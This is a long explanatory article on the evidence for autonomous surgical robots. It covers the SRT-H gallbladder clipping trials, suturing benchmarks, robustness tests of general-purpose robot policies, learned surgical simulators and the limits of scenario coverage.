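The best-known older system is the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), which Krieger developed to stitch two ends of bowel together. In 2016 it did this in a live pig, through a large incision and with a lot of human guidance, according to Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig*. In 2022 a newer version did it by keyhole surgery in four live pigs.

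People marked the tissue before STAR operated, and an endoscope (the camera tube used in keyhole surgery) located the marks with near-infrared and 3D imaging. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* explains that the robot then planned its stitches over the curved surface, while hand-written rules determined which action came next. According to *Autonomous Robotic Surgery*, a person had to approve the plan before the robot carried it out.

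*The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* reports that in the four pigs, STAR placed the needle more consistently than expert surgeons did, and its stitches were more even in spacing and in the amount of tissue they caught. Even stitches are a sensible goal because bowel can leak through a gap. But four animals are far too few to show whether the robot's joins leak less often than surgeons' do.

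The robot also needed many second attempts. *Artificial intelligence in improving the outcome of surgical treatment in colorectal cancer* reports a first-attempt success rate of 66.28% and an average of 0.34 hesitations per stitch, or about seven in a join with 20 stitches. Repeated stitches don't necessarily mean that a person stepped in, but they show that following the plan exactly often wasn't enough.

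STAR depended on marked tissue, a rigid plan and a highly controlled setting, but it operated on the bowel of a living, breathing animal. The learning robots that followed are more adaptable, though researchers have tested the best-known ones on dead tissue and silicone.

### Clipping and cutting pig gallbladders

Krieger's group and its partners report the experiment on eight pig gallbladders in *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025). They used a research version of the da Vinci, a common surgical robot that surgeons normally control from a console. SRT-H stands for Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer. A transformer is the type of neural network behind chatbots.

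The robot performs the middle part of a gallbladder removal. It grasps the neck of the gallbladder, puts three clips on one tube (usually the cystic duct), cuts the tube, and then does the same to the other (usually the artery). *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim et al., 2026) divides this into 17 tasks: one grasp, six clips, two cuts and eight simple returns to a starting position. Eight procedures involved 48 clips and 16 cuts.

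A high-level policy determines what to do, and a low-level policy moves the arms. Every three seconds, the high-level policy uses the five most recent endoscope images to produce a task instruction, such as "place second clip on left tube". It also produces a corrective instruction, such as "move the left gripper closer to me", and a flag that controls which instruction the low-level policy receives. The low-level policy uses this instruction and images from the endoscope and the robot's wrist cameras to generate about two seconds of movement. Because the instructions are in ordinary words, a person can also correct the robot by speaking to it.

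Both policies learned by imitating people. Two research assistants operated the robot on 34 pig gallbladders that were still attached to the liver. Hansen and colleagues call the assistants "non-clinical" and say a surgical resident had trained them, although Cosmos describes the training material as videos of surgeons. The assistants recorded about 20 hours of data, consisting of 13,188 ordinary demonstrations and 5,155 recoveries. In a recovery, the operator deliberately made a mistake, such as missing the grasp, and then corrected it.

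To collect so many demonstrations, the assistants repeated each task many times on the same organ. They used clips that didn't latch and scissors that stopped short of closing, and clipped or cut for real only in the last repetition. They averaged about 540 recordings per organ, so the policies learned from many movements but only 34 anatomies.

The robot then completed all 17 tasks on each of eight gallbladders it had not encountered in training. Nobody moved its arms or corrected it. It corrected itself about six times per procedure on average, according to ZME Science. The team's project page, *SRT-H* (2025), shows three examples: the clip applier reached around both tubes at once, the applier overshot its target, and the grasper missed the gallbladder.

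These corrections explain how the robot could succeed every time with an imperfect planner. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that the high-level policy chose the right task 97% of the time, set the correction flag properly 95% of the time and picked the right correction 70% of the time. At 20 decisions a minute, a 5% error rate means about one wrong flag every minute. Most of these errors evidently did no harm, since the policy decides again three seconds later, although a new decision can't undo a clip or cut that has already been made.

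Kim and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the system to find out which ones mattered. One variant had no corrective instructions, another had no wrist cameras, a third was trained without a later round on language instructions, and a fourth used a single policy instead of two levels. They compared the variants' success rates, speed and ability to recover from errors, and conclude that the two-level design made the robot better at recovering.

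In a separate test, the team put red dye on the tissue to imitate blood. The robot had not seen this in training. The project page states that the robot "still performed well", which is encouraging but isn't a success rate. The dye changed the colour of the tissue but, unlike blood from a cut artery, didn't well up and cover the view. Cosmos reports that the robot also coped with an altered starting position.

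Compared with an expert surgeon, the robot moved its instruments more smoothly and over shorter distances, but took about 41% longer. For this comparison, the team modified the robot's instruments to make the movements without clipping or cutting anything, so that the surgeon could work on the same organs afterwards. The comparison therefore did not test whose clips would hold better.

### What people did for the robot

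People did much of the difficult work before the learned policy took over. Hansen and colleagues report that assistants separated the tissue around the duct and artery until they had the critical view of safety, which is hardest to get in inflamed patients. In the recording setup, a third robot arm held the organ upright, a rack supported it from below, the camera stayed still, and a clamp on the end of the cystic duct kept bile from leaking.

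People also helped during each procedure. The robot paused while someone loaded a new clip or swapped the clip applier for scissors, which is normally a nurse's job. Each gallbladder took six clips and two cuts, which required three tool changes. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* says people changed the tools, although ZME Science lists tool-switching among the robot's own achievements. Surgeons get the same help, so it doesn't make the result less autonomous in any important sense.

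The choice of organs matters more, because the team excluded about 10% of them for abnormal anatomy while collecting the training data. In some, for example, an artery crossed the duct or branched. Only organs with two separable tubes remained. Hansen and colleagues don't say whether the team screened the eight test organs in the same way. If it did, the 100% success rate applies only to accepted cases, and coverage was about 90% before accounting for inflammation. If it didn't, there was still a 43% chance (0.9^8) that none of the eight organs would be abnormal.

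An organ on a rack doesn't move with breathing and has no blood flow. A badly placed clip therefore can't cause a haemorrhage, so the experiment couldn't test how the robot would respond to one. The robot also didn't peel the gallbladder off the liver, take it out or close the wound.

Krieger told Science Friday that the robot corrects small displacements, such as a clip applier that doesn't catch the artery properly, and that the supervising surgeon can take over. All 18 kinds of correction in SRT-H are instrument movements, and none is an instruction to stop and call a surgeon. The correction flag can therefore indicate that a gripper is a few millimetres off, but it wasn't designed to detect an abnormal number of ducts.

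Other experiments have put robots in more realistic settings but given them less to do. In 2025 Long and colleagues had a robot hold tissue aside and pack gauze in vivo. Mistakes in these tasks are usually easier to undo than a cut. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* describes an autonomous assistant that helped a surgeon with a gallbladder removal on a model. The same surgeon also worked with human assistants at three skill levels for comparison. Because a surgeon leads the operation, however, the assistant doesn't have to work out what to do about an unusual patient.

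In 2026 surgeons also operated on pigs by remotely controlling humanoid robots, which puts these operations at level 1 of the autonomy scale, along with the console robots already in hospitals. The operations may show that a humanoid's hands can carry out a surgeon's movements, but they provide no evidence that the robot could choose those movements itself, as Musk's forecast for Optimus requires.

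### Stitching a wound

Stitching has proved much harder for learned policies than clipping. In *SutureBot*, Haworth, Chen and colleagues (2025) created a standard test in which a robot picks up a curved needle, drives it through both sides of a wound in a practice pad, pulls it out and ties a knot. They recorded 1,890 demonstrations, including 454 recoveries, all on the same wound. A person marks on the camera image where the needle should go in and come out.

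Three of the four policies tested were general-purpose *vision-language-action models*, which take images and a written instruction and produce robot movements. These had already been trained on large collections of other material. The fourth, a smaller policy called ACT, learned only from the suturing demonstrations. ACT completed 3 sutures in 10 attempts, and the general-purpose models completed none.

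Haworth and colleagues then changed the conditions for ACT and for π0, the best of the general-purpose models. They used five differently shaped wounds in the same pad, dimmer light from the side, and different gripping tools. The figures below are successes out of ten. When the robot failed a step, the researchers reset the scene by hand and tested the next one.

| Policy and condition | Pick up needle | Drive it through | Pull it out | Tie knot | Whole suture |
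|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT, training wound | 9 | 8 | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| ACT, unseen wounds | 5 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| ACT, new lighting | 3 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| ACT, new tools | 1 | 9 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| π0, training wound | 7 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| π0, unseen wounds | 5 | 6 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

A drop from 3 successes in 10 attempts to 0 in 10 could easily be luck, but 0 in 30 across all three changes is hard to explain that way. The changes were also ordinary ones, since a surgeon meets a differently shaped wound with every patient and different lighting in every operating theatre. The π0 model performed about as well on new wounds as on the old one, but it never finished a suture on either.

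Even when a person chose each task in place of the high-level policy, ACT completed 2 of 10 sutures, so better planning would probably not have helped much. The robot usually had the right task but carried it out badly. Haworth and colleagues point out that the policies have no memory of what came before, which creates uncertainty when the needle disappears into the tissue.

*Open-H-Embodiment* (Nelson, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger project, which collected 780 hours of video paired with records of robot movements, from more than 50 institutions and 20 kinds of robot. The collection includes 499 hours of operations on patients, nearly all from Versius robots. The group trained a policy called GR00T-H on 601 hours of the full collection, starting from Nvidia's general-purpose model GR00T-N1.6, and used part of the collection to build a learned simulator.

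After further training on about six hours of suturing demonstrations, GR00T-H attempted the SutureBot test 20 times. It picked up the needle and passed it to the other gripper every time, drove it through the wound 12 times, and completed 5 sutures, or 25%. The three other policies, which included ACT and the original Nvidia model, completed none. If two policies were equally good, a 5 to 0 gap in 20 attempts each would occur by chance about 5% of the time, so GR00T-H is probably better. But its true completion rate could be from about 9% to 49%.

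ACT had completed 3 of 10 sutures the year before. Nelson and colleagues explain that the instruments had since worn, which changed how their cables moved the tips, and that replacement wrist cameras had slightly different optics. ACT was sensitive to these changes. Surgical robots wear and need repairs all the time, so a policy that stops working because of such changes would need frequent retesting even if every patient were the same.

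The group also tried GR00T-H on pork belly with the skin on, which is closer to a patient than a silicone pad is. They divided a suture into 29 steps, including cutting the thread, and tested each step ten times. The average success rate per step was 64%. The robot tied the knots in all 10 attempts but opened the wound in only 4, and the two cutting steps succeeded in 2 and 3 attempts. The chance of completing a whole suture is therefore much lower than 64%. If the two cutting steps are independent, the robot would get both right in only 6% of sutures, even if it never failed at any other step.

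Nelson and colleagues write that the policy has "no way to detect or respond to unexpected events" such as torn tissue, a broken instrument or a patient who moves. They don't know how it would perform on living tissue, and they want experiments in animals before anyone considers using any part of the system on people.

### How 100% and 25% can both be right

| Experiment | Material | What the robot had to do | Attempts | Result |
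|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRT-H | Pig gallbladder and liver | Clip and cut two exposed tubes | 8 whole sequences | 8 succeeded |
| ACT on SutureBot, 2025 | Practice pad | Place and tie one stitch | 10 whole sutures | 3 succeeded |
| GR00T-H on SutureBot, 2026 | Practice pad | Place and tie one stitch | 20 whole sutures | 5 succeeded |
| GR00T-H on pork belly | Pork belly with skin | 29 steps of one stitch, including cutting the thread | 10 of each step | 64% of attempts at single steps succeeded |

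SRT-H and GR00T-H performed different tasks. SRT-H succeeded in all eight of its attempts, and GR00T-H succeeded in five of twenty. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because these results make a true success rate below 69% implausible for SRT-H and one above about half implausible for GR00T-H.

Haworth and colleagues, several of whom also worked on SRT-H, call the gallbladder tasks "notably less-dexterous" than suturing. A duct held under tension stays roughly still while the clip applier lines up, so the robot can miss, back away and try again. A suturing needle turns in the gripper and disappears into the tissue, and loose thread can lie in a different shape every time. SRT-H also had about 20 hours of demonstrations of its task, compared with about six for GR00T-H, and a separate set of instructions for correcting mistakes. Nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time,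 so it is unclear how much each contributed.

Neither percentage is an estimate of success on a surgeon's case mix, because neither experiment drew its cases from one. The difference between them is also not evidence that surgical robots got worse between 2025 and 2026, or that clipping is solved and suturing is hopeless. SRT-H might do much worse on unscreened organs with bleeding. GR00T-H might do much better with a few hundred more demonstrations of cutting thread, as Nelson and colleagues suggest, since the failures on pork belly were concentrated in a few steps.

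### Would more varied data close the gap?

Many researchers in the field expect that larger and more varied training data would help surgical robots handle new cases. Language and image recognition models became better at handling new material when they learned from such data, and Nelson and colleagues argue that general-purpose robots show the same pattern. Surgical robots have had very little data by comparison. For over a decade, the main public collection contained about three hours of demonstrations.

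The best evidence for this view is the comparison between GR00T-H and the Nvidia model it started from. Both have the same design and were trained on the same suturing demonstrations. The main difference is that GR00T-H was also trained on the 601 hours of surgical recordings. On an unseen wound with different lighting, GR00T-H succeeded at 54% of subtasks and the original model at 30%. GR00T-H also did better on three different kinds of robot. However, the extra recordings made the training data larger and more relevant as well as more varied. The Open-H collection contains 57 hours of suturing and knot tying, and training on the same task might account for much of the gain.

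In an earlier, less encouraging experiment, Haworth and colleagues gave π0 additional training on about 20,000 recordings, mostly of gallbladder surgery, before teaching it to suture. It learned faster but performed no better. Across the four steps of the test, it succeeded in 13 of 40 attempts, compared with 21 of 40 without the extra training. The researchers consider the differences too small to interpret. The result casts some doubt on the idea that any surgical data will help, but less on the claim about variety, because the recordings came from one laboratory and one type of robot.

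When Nelson and colleagues increased the suturing demonstrations from about two hours to six, GR00T-H's average success on subtasks rose from 47% to 73%, while ACT's rose only from 47% to 50%. GR00T-H's failures roughly halved when the data tripled. If this continued, which is a very optimistic assumption, reducing failures from 27% of subtasks to one in a thousand would take about eight more triplings, or some 40,000 hours of demonstrations of a single stitch. Two measurements with ten attempts per subtask can't establish such a trend, and a better design could change it completely. But the calculation shows that a policy can improve quickly and still be far from surgical reliability.

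Open-H covers many robots, institutions and tasks, which should help a policy work with a new camera or a worn cable, but it covers far fewer kinds of patient. Its Versius recordings include 80 hours of gallbladder removal. If each operation lasted an hour, an anatomical variant found in 1% of people would have a 45% chance of never appearing. Only three of the 780 hours come from live animals. The demonstrations are mostly successes, so they contain few examples of things going wrong.

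In principle, surgeons could supply the missing cases. They remove more than 750,000 gallbladders a year in the United States, according to Hansen and colleagues. Recordings of these operations are difficult to collect because hospitals have to protect patients' privacy, ethics boards have to approve the research, and manufacturers don't design their robots to export data. *Surgical WAM* (2026) therefore aims to reduce the amount of data needed, and *SurgVIL* (2026) tries to learn from open-source surgical videos. Ordinary videos are far more plentiful but don't record how the instruments moved, so a policy has to infer the movements from the images.

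Even a complete set of recordings would leave out some of the information surgeons use. Nelson and colleagues note that a single image from a real operation often isn't enough to determine the right next action, which also depends on what has already happened, the patient's history and the surgeon's preferences. Software they trained to label the stages of real gallbladder operations was right about 65% of the time, while SRT-H's high-level policy identified the next task correctly 97% of the time on pig organs. The labels and software were different, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that a procedure is much easier to follow when people have prepared the scene and fixed the sequence.

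More data would also do little to help with unexpected events if the robot has no way to respond to them. A policy might learn to stop when tissue tears if the recordings showed surgeons doing so, but someone would have to record the tears, label them and include stopping among the robot's possible actions. The staged mistakes in the SRT-H experiment show that this can work for errors that the team anticipated and could safely reproduce on a dead pig's organ, but nobody can stage a torn artery in a patient.

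Some engineers prefer to write the checks by hand. *AGRO-SUVIDE* (2026) describes a robot for removing damaged tissue that extracts its skills from one expert demonstration. Each skill has explicit conditions that must hold before it starts and after it finishes, based on camera images and instrument positions. The paper compares this with older systems for suturing, tumour removal and knot tying, in which engineers specified every step. Those systems are fast and easy to inspect but depend heavily on the person who tunes them. Explicit conditions give the robot a clear rule for stopping when a check fails, without requiring thousands of examples.

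## Searching for failures with simulation and deliberate disturbance

In the experiments above, the robots faced only the mishaps that researchers staged or that happened to occur in a few dozen attempts. A problem that affects one patient in a thousand would probably never have come up. Testers can find such problems faster by creating difficult cases on purpose, but the mix of easy and hard cases then no longer matches the mix in practice. A robot that fails 40% of these difficult tests might fail with 1% or 10% of real patients, depending on how often such difficulties arise.

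### Changing conditions one at a time and together

The simplest method is to change one condition and keep everything else the same. *RoboSnap* (2026) describes such a procedure for a real robot working at a table. Testers move the object about 10 cm, turn off the room light, cover the table with a cloth, add cubes and fruit, shift the camera, or start the arm from a different position. Because they make each change separately, they know what caused any drop in performance, but they will miss failures that occur only when two conditions change at once.

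Testing every combination of conditions quickly becomes impractical as conditions are added. Four conditions with three possible values each give 81 combinations, and ten give 59,049. *Pairwise testing* uses a much smaller set of tests, chosen so that every value of each condition appears at least once with every value of every other condition. For a duct-clipping robot with four three-value conditions, nine tests cover all of these pairs.

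| Test | Duct | Fat around it | Light | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short | Little | Dim | Left |
| 2 | Short | Moderate | Normal | Centre |
| 3 | Short | Heavy | Glare | Right |
| 4 | Medium | Little | Normal | Right |
| 5 | Medium | Moderate | Glare | Left |
| 6 | Medium | Heavy | Dim | Centre |
| 7 | Long | Little | Glare | Centre |
| 8 | Long | Moderate | Dim | Right |
| 9 | Long | Heavy | Normal | Left |

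Changing one condition at a time would also take nine tests (one ordinary case and eight changes), but it would cover only 30 of the 54 possible pairs. For ten conditions, about 15 well-chosen tests cover every pair. Testing every pair can still miss failures that occur only when three conditions combine. For example, no test in the table combines a short duct, heavy fat and dim light.

Testing pairs of conditions would have caught most of the faults studied in conventional medical software. *Failure Modes in Medical Device Software* (Wallace and Kuhn, 2001) analysed 15 years of recalls. Of the 109 failures described in enough detail, only three required more than two conditions. But those devices followed rules that programmers had written, so a fault usually lay in one rule and had few triggers. A learned policy responds to the whole camera image, and many small changes may together cause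 a failure. These results therefore only weakly support relying on pairs to test learned policies.

### Searching for the likeliest failure

*Adaptive stress testing* uses an algorithm to choose the disturbances. Testers first build a simulator, a program that calculates what would happen if the robot made a given movement. They include random events such as camera noise, breathing and slipping tissue, and give each a probability. At every moment of a simulated operation, the search algorithm picks which events occur. It earns a large reward if the robot fails and loses points for choosing improbable events. Over many runs, it learns to find sequences that end in failure and have the largest value of

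p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ,

where each p is the probability of one chosen event, given what has already happened.

Suppose a robot cuts the wrong duct if its camera image jumps by a centimetre, which has a probability of one in 10,000. It also cuts the wrong duct if the patient breathes deeply, then the tissue slips, then smoke drifts past, each with a probability of one in ten. This sequence has a probability of one in 1,000, so it is ten times as likely as the camera jump, although none of its events is dramatic. A tester listing dangers by hand might easily overlook it.

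Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues (2015) applied the method to aircraft in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*. They searched for the most likely ways two planes could nearly collide despite the warning system. Researchers later used the method on simulated cars. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) reports that the search tends to find crashes that no driver could have avoided and to keep finding the same kind of failure. Corso and colleagues reduced both problems by adding knowledge about driving to the reward that guides the search.

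The result also depends on the probabilities that testers supply. If they underestimate how often tissue slips, the search will be less likely to find failures that involve slipping. The most likely path to failure doesn't give the robot's overall failure rate either, since thousands of less likely paths may contribute more in total. A search that finds no failures may have stopped too early.

### Breaking parts on purpose

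*Fault injection* means deliberately making a component malfunction. A tester might freeze the camera image for half a second, add 5 mm to a reported arm position, or delay a command, and then record whether the robot detects the fault before it does harm. This shows whether the safety checks work, which normal operation rarely does.

In *Systems-Theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems*, Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues (2015) tested RAVEN II, an open-source research robot that a surgeon controls from a console. They first worked out which situations could endanger a patient and what might cause them, then used a program to insert faults into different parts of the robot's control software. For their demonstration, they chose scenarios that resembled real incidents reported to the FDA.

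In a 2016 study, *Targeted Attacks on Teleoperated Surgical Robots*, the group inserted harmful commands at critical moments. Some got past the robot's safety checks and made its arms jump or caused an unwanted halt. The researchers then added software that calculates, before the motors respond, where each command would move the arm. It detected harmful commands with an average accuracy of 90%.

But fault injection won't reveal that a robot can clip the wrong duct while every component works properly, unless testers also count misread images as faults. And testers can inject only the faults they have thought of.

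### Models, cadavers and animals

Physical tests avoid the need to calculate how tissue behaves. A silicone model can contain almost any arrangement of ducts, including a duct with two channels, but silicone doesn't tear or stick like inflamed tissue. Human cadavers have real anatomy and sometimes real scars, but they don't bleed unless someone pumps fluid through the vessels, and their tissue handles differently from living tissue. Live pigs breathe and bleed, but laboratory pigs are usually young and healthy, without years of gallstone disease.

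A team could therefore test an unusual duct in silicone, scarring in a cadaver and bleeding in a pig, yet never test all three together. Physical tests are also slow. Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* that people have to calibrate the robot and cameras for each task, reset the scene by hand after every attempt, and usually run attempts one after another on a single machine. Tests on tissue may also need ethical approval. These constraints are the main reason for doing most of the searching in simulation.

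### How disturbance affects general-purpose robots

Researchers have studied the effects of disturbance most extensively on policies for general-purpose robots, including π0, which was also tested on suturing, as described earlier. Much of this work uses LIBERO, a standard set of simulated household tasks such as putting a soup can in a basket. Its test scenes closely resemble its training scenes, and many policies succeed more than 90% of the time.

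In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) disturbed these scenes in seven ways. In undisturbed scenes, π0 succeeded 94% of the time and a version of another policy, OpenVLA-OFT, succeeded 98% of the time. The table shows their success rates on the disturbed scenes. It also includes OpenVLA-OFT after extra training on such scenes and MCF-Proto, a newer policy from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026).

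| Disturbance | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, extra training | MCF-Proto, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera moved | 14% | 56% | 93% | 70% |
| Arm starts in a new position | 6% | 22% | 30% | 66% |
| Instruction reworded | 59% | 81% | 86% | 80% |
| Lighting changed | 85% | 93% | 95% | 98% |
| Background changed | 81% | 91% | 94% | 93% |
| Image blurred or distorted | 79% | 79% | 89% | 84% |
| Objects added or moved | 69% | 69% | 78% | 82% |

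Lighting and background mattered less than geometry. If the camera moves, the same object appears in a different part of the image, and a policy that links image positions directly to arm movements will reach for the wrong place. Some of the disturbances, which Fei and colleagues call modest, moved the camera to twice its usual distance or by at least 15 degrees around the scene. A surgeon's camera also moves during an operation, so a surgical robot would have to cope with changes in viewpoint, though not necessarily such large ones.

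The size of the disturbance explains much of the difference between headline results. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *LIBERO-PRO* that policies with scores above 90% fell to 0% on some tests when objects moved or the task changed. When they moved objects by increasing amounts, π0 failed completely beyond a certain distance, while its successor π0.5 still succeeded sometimes up to about twice that distance. Testers can therefore produce almost any score by choosing how far to move objects, so a score means little unless they also report the distance.

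The results for wording are misleading in a different way. OpenVLA-OFT does well with reworded instructions, but on one set of tasks it also did about as well as before when Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank. When they asked for tomato sauce instead of the usual soup, success dropped nearly to zero, and policies often carried on with the original task. Zhou and colleagues saw a policy fetch the usual bottle when the instruction was a string of random letters, and reach for the bottle's usual place after they had removed it. A policy that ignores its instructions will pass any test in which rewording leaves the right action unchanged, so testers also need disturbances that should change what the robot does, such as showing a surgical robot a duct that it should refuse to clip.

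Fei and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times for each pair of disturbances they studied, and found that the two together generally did more damage than they would if they acted independently. Under independence, for example, a disturbance that leaves 80% of the original successes and one that leaves 60% would together leave 48%. This finding weakens any argument that a robot will handle an inflamed gallbladder with a short duct because it has handled each problem alone.

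Testers also have to check that the tasks can still be done when disturbances are combined. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) reports that five very different policies all scored between 9% and 13% on three combinations, although they scored at least 70% on each disturbance separately. The test used eight tasks, so a policy that always completed one and never completed the others would score 12.5%. The combinations may have made most of the tasks impossible or interfered with the scoring. The researchers had reviewed each single-disturbance test six times, but they hadn't reviewed the combinations.

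### Whether newer policies do better

Newer policies do better on average but still have large weaknesses. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% overall on the LIBERO-Plus tests, compared with about 70% for the best policy in the original study before extra training. But its score was only 60.9% with a moved camera. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), six recent policies averaged 58% when the camera moved and 60% when the robot changed. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) reports that when two objects swapped places, its policy failed every attempt on all five tasks tested.

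*LIBERO-Pro2.0* compared 17 policies under disturbances introduced before the robot started or midway through the task. The success rate of GR00T N1.7, a later version of the Nvidia model behind the suturing policy GR00T-H, dropped from 90% to 60% with changes beforehand and to 64% with changes midway. The best policy, LingBot-VA, dropped from 98.5% to 69% and 82% respectively. One persistent disturbance to how the robot carried out its movements left 15 of the 17 policies at 5% or below, while the other two reached 72% and 87%. An average over many disturbances can hide a near-total failure like this.

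*LIBERO-Pro2.0* also tested possible responses to a disturbance. Pausing raised average success by 19 to 28 percentage points for four of five policies but lowered it by 16 points for the fifth. Repeating movements recorded in an undisturbed run made all five perform worse. The scene may have changed after a disturbance, so a robot has to look again before it retries.

Tests on real robots show similar weaknesses, though with far fewer attempts. *Ego Guidance* (2026) tested π0.5 on moving a cucumber and handing over a flower, with ten attempts at each. Adding a carrot beside the cucumber and extra flowers beside the flower cut its successes from 18 in 20 to 7 in 20, a drop too large to be plausibly due to chance. Surgeons make the same kind of mistake when they confuse the main bile duct with the cystic duct.

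Developers can often fix a weakness once they know about it. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) describes training on recordings redrawn from new viewpoints, which raised success with a moved camera from 17% to 87% without reducing success from the usual viewpoint. Such training makes the robot more useful, but it also makes the disturbance familiar, so a good score afterwards is weaker evidence of how the robot handles the unexpected. To measure that, testers need to keep some kinds of disturbance out of training.

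### A simulator that learned from surgical video

The household simulators calculate physics from written rules, which is much harder for soft, wet tissue that a robot can stretch and cut. *Cosmos-H-Surgical-Simulator*, which Nelson and colleagues built alongside GR00T-H, learned from recordings instead. It starts with one camera image and a list of 12 instrument movements, and generates the next 12 video frames, a little over a second of surgery. It then repeats the process from the last of these frames. A policy that chooses each set of movements based on the generated images can attempt a whole task without using a real robot.

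The simulator was trained on 32 datasets covering nine kinds of robot. To test it, the team replayed recorded movements in it for 72 frames and compared the generated video with the real one, measuring the average difference between pixels and the similarity of the images' structure. The two videos matched closely in scenes with practice pads and other bench equipment, but less closely in scenes with tissue, where lighting varies and instruments often hide the view.

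Nelson and colleagues caution that these measures don't show whether the instruments are in the right place or whether their contact with tissue is physically plausible. A clip is a small part of an image, so a simulated video could match the real one almost perfectly but show the clip closed around a duct that the real clip missed. When a policy produces new movements, there is also no real video to compare with the simulated one.

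The team hasn't yet compared this simulator's evaluations of policies with real trials. The best evidence comes from its predecessor, Cosmos-Surg-dVRK, which covers one type of robot. Zbinden and colleagues trained three policies, saved each halfway through training and at the end, and tested these six versions on four suturing tasks. Each version attempted each task ten times on the real robot and again in simulation from the same starting images. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.72 when people judged the simulated videos and 0.76 when software did (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship).

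However, by the human judges' count, simulated success rates were on average 14 percentage points higher than real ones. Sometimes the simulated video showed a needle snapping into a gripper that had missed it. When the researchers left failed attempts out of the simulator's training data, the gap rose to 33 points. Open-H, the collection used to train the newer simulator, consists mostly of successes, so that simulator may also overestimate success rates.

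Zbinden and colleagues also tested a version of SRT-H without wrist cameras on three gallbladder tasks. It succeeded in 8 of 9 simulated trials and 7 of 9 real ones. Nine trials are too few to establish whether the simulator predicts failures, because a simulator that showed success every time would have differed from the real result by two trials instead of one.

A correlation of 0.7 is high enough to discard weak policies early, and Nelson and colleagues used the older simulator this way while developing GR00T-H, before testing on real robots. It is far too weak to certify an injury rate as low as the surgeons' 0.3%. If a policy scored 95% in simulation, subtracting the average excess would suggest a real score of 81%, but the uncertainty in that average alone gives a range of 75% to 87%.

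### What the simulator's makers left out

The main objection to all simulated testing is that a simulator contains only what its makers built into it or what it learned from data. If nobody models a duct with two channels and none appears in the training videos, a robot can complete a million simulated operations without meeting one. Running more operations would make the result look more certain without adding the missing case. A learned simulator may also lack the same cases as the policy if both learned from the same recordings, as they did with the older surgical simulator.

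Defenders can reply that a search may still find new combinations of familiar problems. If the simulator includes a deep breath, a slip and a puff of smoke, nobody has to imagine all three occurring together. This partly answers the objection, since many edge cases are such combinations, but it doesn't help with problems the simulator leaves out.

Another reply is to feed recorded incidents into the simulator, as Alemzadeh and colleagues did with the FDA reports. A developer can turn each real accident or near miss into a permanent test, vary its details and run it again after every software update. Over time, the simulator comes to include problems its makers never imagined. But people have to notice and describe an incident first, and surgeons often miss a bile duct injury during the operation. This approach also doesn't protect the first patient with a new problem.

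Developers can also compare simulated failure rates with real ones. If the simulator predicts that a clip will slip in 5% of attempts, a few hundred attempts on real tissue can show whether that rate is roughly right. If it predicts an injury once in 10,000 operations, checking the rate would require the huge trial that simulation was supposed to replace. Accuracy on common failures makes predictions about rare ones somewhat more credible, but rare failures may have different causes.

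These replies make simulation much more convincing as a way to find failures than as proof that few remain. If a simulated robot cuts the wrong duct, engineers can recreate the scene on a bench and see whether the real robot does the same. A failure confirmed this way is useful even if the simulator is wrong about many other things. Engineers have no similar independent check for a long run of simulated successes.

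### What "scenario coverage" measures

Developers sometimes summarise this kind of testing as *scenario coverage*, the share of a chosen list of situations that they have tested. This is separate from a robot's coverage of patients. The figure depends on what they count. For example, the nine tests in the pairwise table cover 100% of pairs of values, 33% of the possible sets of three values and 11% of complete combinations.

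High scenario coverage shows that testers worked through their list, and it can expose obvious gaps, such as a robot that nobody has tested in dim light. But it measures progress only through what ISO 21448 calls known scenarios, so it doesn't cover situations missing from the list. Estimating unseen kinds of case from the kinds that appeared only once doesn't fill this gap, because that method requires patients as they arrive, and testers choose their scenarios.

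Testing a situation once also doesn't establish that the robot handles it reliably. According to *DIVA* (2026), the LIBERO-Plus set has 10,030 variants, and the standard procedure runs each one once. By the equation for failure-free tests, a single success is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95% in that variant. Testers can get a better estimate by pooling similar variants, but they must assume that the variants are about equally difficult for the robot.

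The overall score also depends on the proportions of each situation the testers chose. LIBERO-Plus includes 1,599 variants with camera changes, 16% of its total, but in a hospital such changes might occur in every operation or hardly ever. To estimate a real failure rate from such tests, a developer would have to weight each result by how often that situation occurs among patients, which is often unknown for rare situations.

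## Clinical trials of machines that act on patients

Researchers running a clinical trial don't have to guess how often each difficulty occurs, because they can observe it in the patients. But the mix of cases may still differ from a practitioner's, since researchers exclude some patients and the machine may reject others. None of the learned surgical policies described above has been tested in a clinical trial. A robot that draws blood has, and the FDA authorised its sale in the United States on 19 August 2026.

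Aletta, a robot made by the Dutch company Vitestro, draws blood. This is far simpler than removing a gallbladder, but phlebotomists, the people trained to do it, also see patients whose bodies differ from textbook descriptions. A vein may be deep, thin or scarred, or may roll away from the needle. Three older machines also went through trials: one mills bone, one cuts away prostate tissue and one sedates patients. Their histories help in judging Aletta's results.

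### How Aletta finds a vein, and when it stops

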